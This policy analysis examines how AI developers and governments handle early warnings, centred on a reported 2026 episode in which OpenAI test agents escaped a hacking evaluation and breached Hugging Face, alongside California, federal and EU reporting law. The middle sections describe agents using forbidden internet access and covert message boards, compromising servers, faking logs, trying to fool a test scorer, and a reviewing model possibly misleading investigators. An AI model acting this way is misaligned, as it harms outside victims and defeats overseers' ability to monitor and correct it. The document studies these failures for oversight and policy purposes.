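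About a dozen OpenAI employees had reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account, and some wanted to report it. False alarms are a good reason not to forward automated flags, but a much weaker reason to hold back an account like this one. Whether OpenAI should have reported it depends partly on how many other accounts looked equally alarming to its reviewers that month. If there were thousands and OpenAI had reported them all, this one might have been overlooked.

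The espionage case warranted a lower threshold for reporting because a false warning would have done less harm. A false report about a teenager can send armed officers to a family's home, while a company falsely warned of an intrusion only has to search its logs.

### Privacy and prevention

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the legal scholar Michael Geist (2026) argues against making companies report more, because low thresholds would subject innocent users to police investigations "or worse" and encourage companies to watch their customers more closely. The same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write. The sociologist Mike Zajko, quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, adds that these companies already hold vast amounts of sensitive information and that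 compulsory sharing with police would make existing privacy problems worse. OpenAI has argued that too many referrals could distress young people when officers turn up unannounced. Reporting may also deter people with violent thoughts from confiding in a chatbot that might otherwise have steered them towards help.

Supporters of a duty to report reply that companies are now making decisions about public safety on their own. Solomon said after the February meeting that internal review "alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". Vincent Paquin, a psychiatry researcher at McGill University, told Global News that the case showed the risk of letting developers decide for themselves what counts as an adequate safety framework. OpenAI's software had already scanned the conversations and its employees had reviewed them, so a referral would have widened an existing intrusion on privacy.

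Geist accepts that a report would have been better in hindsight, but would judge the company by its procedures and whether it followed them, and wants those procedures made public. Publishing them would have helped here, because lawmakers could have objected to the word "imminent" before anyone died. But publication alone would not have got the warning to anyone, and people are still in danger if a company follows a bad rule.

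The stronger case is for a narrow duty to report that begins only after human review and covers credible threats of serious violence, imminent or not. Reports could go to a specialist desk that includes mental health staff, and companies could publish how many accounts they review and how many they refer. A legislature has a better claim than a developer to set the threshold for reporting, because its voters include both the people who might be attacked and the people who might be wrongly reported. But applying one rule everywhere would be dangerous, because in a country whose police treat criticism of the government as a threat, companies could be required to report dissidents to them.

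## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: warning signs inside one company

The hackers and the British Columbia user were customers, so in each case the developer had a warning about someone else. In July 2026 the danger came from OpenAI's own tests. The company was measuring how well its models could hack when run as AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without supervision. Agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of its software.

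No one at OpenAI had told the agents to do this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Both ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, but its staff had seen related signs three times in the seven weeks before the intrusion.

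### Three signs before the intrusion

The first warning sign came around 26 May, when "an internal team" (OpenAI's technical report does not describe it further) saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for each other. The team also saw agents using the internet when their tests did not allow it.

On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

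The third sign, a server outage, was harder to miss. Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded a software server inside OpenAI and knocked it out. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, rebuilt it and closed the known gaps, which incidentally wiped the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet and had started a new board.

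On 5 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or what it meant, although one team had known about it for about 40 days and the on-call responders for eight. Some OpenAI employees knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet, but that knowledge did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. Metz and Stone's Bloomberg report was less exact in saying that OpenAI "knew".

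OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Some allowance for hindsight is fair, because the agents' task was to hack and signs of hacking may have looked like part of the test. OpenAI also runs many evaluations at once, and people familiar with its practices told Reuters that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. But if OpenAI had paused the test over a false alarm, it would have lost only some time.

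*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report of 29 September about two employees who emailed top executives months before the intrusion, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, no new security measures followed. The employees are anonymous, but the newspaper saw the messages. If their account is right, the executives received an early sign of unsafe competition, or at least of haste, and judged it while they had a release date to meet.

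### Two companies with half the evidence each

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and cut the intruder off, then published a notice on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system, but the company could not identify the model that powered it. The company advised users to replace their access tokens and said it had informed law enforcement. Reuters' sources identified the agency as the FBI.

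After reading the notice, OpenAI thought it might be a victim of the intrusion. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its own systems, where agents were still running. Responders began stopping the hacking tests about five and a half hours later, but they had not yet connected the alert with Hugging Face.

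On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had stolen them, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this request. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

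| Sign | Who at OpenAI saw it | Days until the intrusion began (11 July) | Days until OpenAI alerted Hugging Face (20 July) | Days until OpenAI told the public (21 July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and forbidden internet use, about 26 May | An internal team | 46 | 55 | 56 |
| Network alert, 27 June | On-call responders | 14 | 23 | 24 |
| Compromised server, 5 July | Incident responders and their leaders | 6 | 15 | 16 |
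| Alert on OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | Security staff | Began 8 days earlier | 1 | 2 |

These figures understate the delay for the early signs, because in July Hugging Face and the public heard about the intrusion but not what came before it. The public learned that staff had seen the first two signs only when the technical report came out on 26 August, 92 days after the first sign and 60 days after the second.

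OpenAI did warn one outside company quickly. On 6 July, a day after responders found the compromised server, it told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software. Security teams routinely tell suppliers about flaws, but they had no similar practice for reporting that test agents were getting onto the internet and working together, and it was less obvious whom to tell. Hugging Face would have been a reasonable choice, since agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials on 13 May and again on 26 May. OpenAI has found no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July intrusion. Still, anyone who had followed up the team's sighting by checking where the agents went online could have found a company to warn.

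A separate problem is that the intrusion was not connected to OpenAI's agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's notice. Hugging Face had traces of the intruder and OpenAI had records of the agents, and they found the match less than a day after comparing credentials. The public notice listed no technical traces that other companies could search for in their logs. Exchanging such traces confidentially on 17 July might have saved three days, though the intrusion was over by then. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement did not provide for this exchange because Hugging Face is not a member. It would have allowed OpenAI to alert the other five members in May, since acting without human direction is one of the agreement's capabilities of concern.

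### What Reuters and OpenAI dispute

OpenAI's first public statement, OpenAI (2026), described the break-in at Hugging Face and added that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the alert on OpenAI's systems on 19 July, but the statement gave no date, and a reader could easily think OpenAI had spotted the intrusion into Hugging Face by itself.

Reuters soon reported otherwise, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Sources familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the intruder and alerted the FBI. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three others said the companies first communicated about the hack around 20 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when asked what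 they were.

The technical report later confirmed that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, which *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists among the main findings. Wolf's and OpenAI's accounts differ on the date of first contact, which OpenAI gives as 17 July. Both can be right if Wolf meant the first conversation about OpenAI's part in the hack.

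On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May and used it as another message board (NDTV carried the story as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*). Two people said OpenAI officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI called the claims about its legal team false and said the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, so it would not have belonged in a report on that incident.

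The second dispute is closer to the July intrusion. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, a 27-year-old independent researcher in Bielefeld with no access to OpenAI's records, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers from 13 May. He argues that catching this in May could have prevented the July break-in. Researchers who reviewed the evidence told Reuters that the activity looked like a search for weaknesses and went beyond what OpenAI had described, though they saw no sign that the agents had got in. An OpenAI spokesperson replied in The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* that the company had disclosed the event of 13 May and had privately notified Hugging Face of the new findings. OpenAI had mentioned one use of a stolen credential that day, but Wiedermann-Moeller's findings gave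 a fuller picture.

### The outside inquiry

OpenAI invited two research groups to investigate: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

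OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which is 18 days. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they hide their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute? (OpenAI asked for this one.)

The researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs. They also did not examine whether the episode was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour.

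The period therefore excluded the sighting in late May. It included the alert of 27 June and the compromised server of 5 July, but none of the questions covered how staff had handled them. Nearly all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later.

The researchers spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and had about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board in the main week. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The most common aim in the agents' reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

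The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They also had so much text to review that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read much of it. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

METR took no payment for the work but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, and METR states that any important removals are noted in the report. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It says these concerns affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

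The inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July and a reasonable guide to why they did it. It cannot show whether OpenAI should have acted sooner, and the researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that it is still unclear what OpenAI knew and when, and that the researchers had hardly touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures".

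The fullest source on the missed signals is the company that missed them. Its admission is believable because it is embarrassing, but the September discoveries show that it was incomplete. METR wants more than it got in this case. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside experts to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and study their training data.

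Public authorities could in principle demand the answers that the inquiry left out, though in this case their demands came after the harm. California officials held that state law had not required OpenAI to report the intrusion, but the state's attorney general has opened an investigation. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August.

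### Did one disclosure lead to others?

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Neither Sabin nor Mission Local mentions a similar disclosure by Google.

The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the others. The companies may have searched their old test records after reading about Hugging Face and found incidents they had missed, in which case the news served as a useful warning. Or they may already have known about the incidents and decided that disclosing them was safer once a rival had taken the worst of the publicity. Knowing when each company first noticed its own incident would help to distinguish these explanations. Each might also have gone public anyway, since models with similar abilities were undergoing similar tests. Such behaviour was not rare, as The Decoder reports that METR has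 recorded 44 incidents at the large developers in which agents defied what users wanted, escaped from tests or falsified their results.

OpenAI's later conduct suggests that outside pressure mattered. Reuters found that the company acknowledged some further incidents only after third parties reported them publicly.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' written reasoning now alerts security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The test on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, whereas the new rule would have required someone to show that continuing was safe.

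OpenAI is also adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. The procedure is meant to define which teams must take part, who may order a halt, and which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get round restrictions and unauthorised cooperation between agents. This addresses the failure of early July, when the security team repaired a server without its leaders knowing that the agents were organising. The company was still developing much of the procedure in August.

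OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been useful, but warnings from its employees had already given it 46, 14 and 6 days' notice. More alerts will help only if the people who receive them treat them differently from those three warnings. The new procedure also leaves OpenAI to decide whether to warn outsiders. The company will notify affected parties "where appropriate", and the procedure includes no step for telling a public authority.

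## California's reporting law and the gap in United States federal law

California has a law on reporting AI safety incidents, the first of its kind in the United States, but according to state officials, OpenAI had no duty to tell the state about the Hugging Face intrusion. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

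### Which developers and which incidents

The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework, and only large ones face penalties. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue could therefore fail to report an incident without risking a fine under the Act.

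There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to bring out this behaviour does not count.

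A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

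The first three kinds of incident require harm that has already happened. Only the fourth can cover an early signal, and it concerns the model's behaviour rather than the customer's, so the Act does not cover most misuse signals. The espionage campaign that Anthropic found in 2025 predates the Act, but a developer would probably not have to report an identical campaign today, because people directed the attack and it caused no known injury or billion-dollar loss. The British Columbia account would not qualify either, because a customer writing about gun violence fits none of the four definitions.

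### Deadlines, confidentiality and penalties

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office gives the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later.

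Members of the public may also report incidents. The Cal OES web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs them and developers to the same confidential portal, under the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

Large developers also have to send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. This duty goes further than incident reporting in that it covers unreleased models and does not depend on anyone getting hurt. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, so the office would learn about something like the agents' message board only if the developer had decided that it mattered to catastrophic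 risk.

All of these documents are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the state attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must also give the Legislature and the governor an annual report that combines and anonymises information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because the definitions are so narrow, the first annual report may cover very few incidents.

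A company can be penalised for failing to report or for breaking its own published safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

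The Act also relies mainly on whistleblowers to report signs of unsafe competition. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A company may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. In the case of the engineer who saw managers cut weapons tests from six weeks to ten days, the cut is a violation if the company's framework promised six weeks. If the framework didn't specify a length, the engineer would need reason to think the shorter tests had created such a danger, which is much harder to know from inside one team.

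### Why the intrusion did not count

On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The hack fairly clearly did not meet three of the four definitions.

The first definition does not apply because the agents copied Hugging Face's software, not the weights of a frontier model, and nobody was injured. The third also requires an injury, so it does not apply either, though OpenAI had certainly lost control of its agents. The second is a closer fit. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and had evaded their developer, which matches two of the three types of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, but there is no evidence of damage anywhere near $1 billion.

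The fourth definition is harder to rule out because it requires no injury, and the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggested in July, when it said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

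The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, a phrase the Act does not explain. Hundreds of agents broke into another company, which looks like good evidence that it did, but a lawyer for the developer could answer that they did so only to get the answers to a test. Snow also testified about two weeks before OpenAI's technical report and METR's findings came out, so unless OpenAI had briefed the office privately, officials reached their view without the best evidence on deception.

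The developer first decides whether an event qualifies for reporting. If the developer decides it doesn't, it files nothing and the office has nothing to review. The office could consider this case only because OpenAI had made it public. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### The office, the law's author and OpenAI

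A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the outcome, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for a phishing email or a stolen laptop, which could happen at any business, but in this case AI models carried out the attack. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Assembly, the reporting system is meant to track "severe or high-risk events". The intrusion was arguably high-risk even if the damage was modest.

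Wiener's opinion of the law changed over the year. In February, Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that Wiener thought SB 53 would make a good national standard. In July, just after the intrusion became public, Wiener told KQED that the law was still strong. By September, Wiener was saying that the earlier bill should have become law because it would have covered the intrusion and given the state several ways to require action. Nobody can test that claim, and Wiener, who was then running for Congress and has since won, had a political interest in making it. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

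On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that it was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. Under the request, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defines these as conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger protections against models that get round a developer's own security.

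This would close part of the gap, because it covers models still in testing and does not require an injury. But the quoted request is for a duty to monitor, which is of limited use to the public if the company may keep the results to itself. The definition also fits the July intrusion much better than the signs that came before it. A message board shared by test agents, or a compromised server inside OpenAI, does not obviously threaten an outsider's confidential information. If lawmakers used this definition as the reporting threshold, they would probably still learn of the next intrusion only after agents had started probing someone else's systems.

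### Shorter deadlines and more reports

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to propose changes to the law. The changes were meant to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the Hugging Face attack as an example of what the new definition should include.

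Recommendations released in November would expand incident reporting, set minimum safety standards and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

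None of this is binding until the Legislature acts, and legislators cannot introduce new bills before 7 December. The prospects for legislation look good. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law, and Bauer-Kahan committed legislators to a package of bills at an October hearing (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

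New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The dates from the OpenAI case, in which the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, show how much the deadline can matter. The table assumes, contrary to SB 53 as it stands, that each sign was reportable and that the deadline ran from the day staff saw it.

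| What OpenAI staff saw | Report due under a 48-hour rule | Report due under a 72-hour rule | Report due under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board, about 26 May | 28 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Network alert, 27 June | 29 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Compromised server, 5 July | 7 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| Link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 22 July | 23 July | 4 August |

Either of the shorter deadlines would have required reports on all of the first three signs before the intrusion began, while the 15-day deadline would have required a report on only the first. The last row shows that once OpenAI knew what had happened, even a 48-hour rule would not have informed the state any sooner, because the company told the public on 21 July.

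The deadline matters less than the definition, because a short deadline has no effect on events that nobody has to report. CSIS found that every current state bill on frontier AI defines catastrophic risk with thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires faster reporting than California's law, but it too focuses on disasters, and it lacks California's whistleblower protections.

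A wider definition would bring in more reports to sort. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats the sorting of incident information as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It recommends that the state ensure government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also predicts that such incidents will become more frequent, so the office may have to start sorting reports before it has much experience recognizing serious ones.

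SB 53 sets no scale of severity, no time limit for the office's review and no action that must follow. A sensible first step would be to separate reports of ongoing danger, where a call to another company or the police might help that day, from reports that are useful for comparison with others. The report about the May message board might have gone into the second group. A similar report from another developer a week later would have been a reason to move both to the first.

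Short deadlines can make sorting harder because, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, rushed reports are less reliable. But SB 53 already requires only a brief first statement and allows later amendments, so legislators could shorten the deadline without requiring a full explanation within 48 hours.

### What federal law covers

The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. An explainer from the broadcaster CNA on 16 September set out which existing rules might apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The deadline runs from that decision, not from the discovery of the incident, and an incident can endanger the public without mattering much to investors. Laws in all 50 states require notice when a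 breach exposes certain personal information, but an AI agent that escapes from a test may expose none.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include hiding known dangers or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. In October the agency confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry had begun in the summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

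Subpoenas can force companies to hand over records they would not volunteer, including the internal warnings that METR agreed not to examine. But they work less well as a warning system, because the agency must already suspect something before it knows what to ask for. The same limit applies to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for its agents' cyberattacks. Fear of such lawsuits may make companies more careful, but it may also make them more reluctant to write down or share early warnings they are unsure about.

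Several members of Congress want to add a reporting duty. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Moran introduced in June 2026, would give companies seven days to report and set a 48-hour limit for telling Congress. Seven days from the server compromise on 5 July would have ended on 12 July, halfway through the intrusion. The requirement to tell Congress goes further than SB 53, which lets the office withhold a report from legislators until the annual summary. CNA describes a federal bill that would cover attempts by models to evade human oversight, which its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". That threshold is much closer to an early signal than any of California's first three definitions.

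Three larger proposals would give the government its own view of the models. Transformer compared them in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in where they would put officials:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have less to measure a company's conduct against.
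- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The Hugging Face intrusion involved an unreleased model, which approval at release might come too late to catch.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. An evaluator on the premises in May might have heard about the message board without waiting for a report. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to begin.

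None of these bills is law. Meanwhile, the federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and March 2026 recommendations in which the White House asked Congress to override those laws. After Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find software flaws on a large scale, the White House considered requiring government review of new models before release, but the order it issued in June made the review voluntary.

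### Is a state emergency office the right recipient?

The Office of Emergency Services has a great advantage over every federal agency because a law requires companies to report to it. California's courts can enforce that law because some of the largest AI developers are based in the state, and the people who run the reporting portal already deal with cyberattacks. The office is also gaining some specialist knowledge, as one member of the group that wrote the Carnegie study now works there. Another member, Tino Cuéllar, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI, which suggests that experts with no ties to the companies are hard to find.

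But earthquakes and wildfires in California mostly hurt people there, whereas OpenAI's agents also took over a German website. If a developer in San Francisco reported an attack on a water utility abroad, SB 53 would not require the office to warn the utility. The Act allows the office to forward a report to the federal government but does not require this, and does not mention foreign governments, other developers or the likely victims. The office is also part of Governor Newsom's administration, and in August it had to say publicly whether his own law had worked. CalMatters describes Newsom as a likely presidential contender, and his announcement of the November recommendations attacks President Trump's AI policy. A warning of national importance could become part of that political dispute.

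The proposed shutdown power would make the office's judgement matter more. Under the November plan, officials could halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and the order would take effect before a court reviewed it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance. The state could therefore shut down a model used all over the world, though only Californians can vote out the officials responsible. That may be acceptable in a real emergency, since a developer could challenge the order in court and the state would have to lift it once the danger passed. But accountability to Californians alone is a weaker basis for routinely deciding which uncertain warnings to share with the rest of the world.

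The office would be better as the first recipient of reports than as the final one. Legislators could require it to pass serious reports to a named federal agency within a day or two, and to warn identifiable targets directly, wherever they are. SB 53 also lets the office accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this option must meet the federal standard, and violates state law if it doesn't. The federal rule need not require any reports to go to California. The federal government could therefore take over the handling of reports without a dispute over state powers, if it wrote a rule strong enough to qualify. A victim outside the United States would still depend on an American agency deciding to warn them.

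## The European Union: two reporting channels and a scientific panel that can raise alerts

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies that offer AI in the 27 member states, wherever they are based. It sets up two channels for reporting serious incidents. A company whose product has a sensitive use, such as controlling a water supply or screening job applicants, reports to a national authority. A company with one of the most capable general-purpose models reports to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists, who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model without waiting for the company to report.

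### The two channels

Article 73 covers products with sensitive uses, which the Act calls high-risk systems. It requires the provider to report a serious incident to the product safety regulator, called the market surveillance authority, in the member state where the incident occurred (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*). An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of several kinds of harm. The reporting deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the provider learns of the incident.

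| Harm | Latest day for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law protecting individuals | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

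These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm or probably did, and after a death, it must report as soon as it suspects this. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the causes. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, whether or not it has acted.

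Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also add models trained with less computing. Providers of all these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't say how many days that allows, but the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show they are complying, does. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the code allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the whole code.

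These definitions cover far smaller harms than the catastrophes in California's law, but in most cases the harm must already have happened. A provider can report when there is a "reasonable likelihood" that its system caused the harm, but a likelihood of future harm does not count. The customer assembling an attack on a water utility has not yet disrupted anything, and neither had the agents leaving each other messages in May. The code's category of cybersecurity breaches comes closest to an early signal, because a break-in often comes before the damage.

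### Which duties apply in December 2026

Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but it currently has little to apply to. Six days earlier, an amending regulation (text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) had postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The amendment did not change Article 73's start date, but until the postponed rules start, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. Most systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards.

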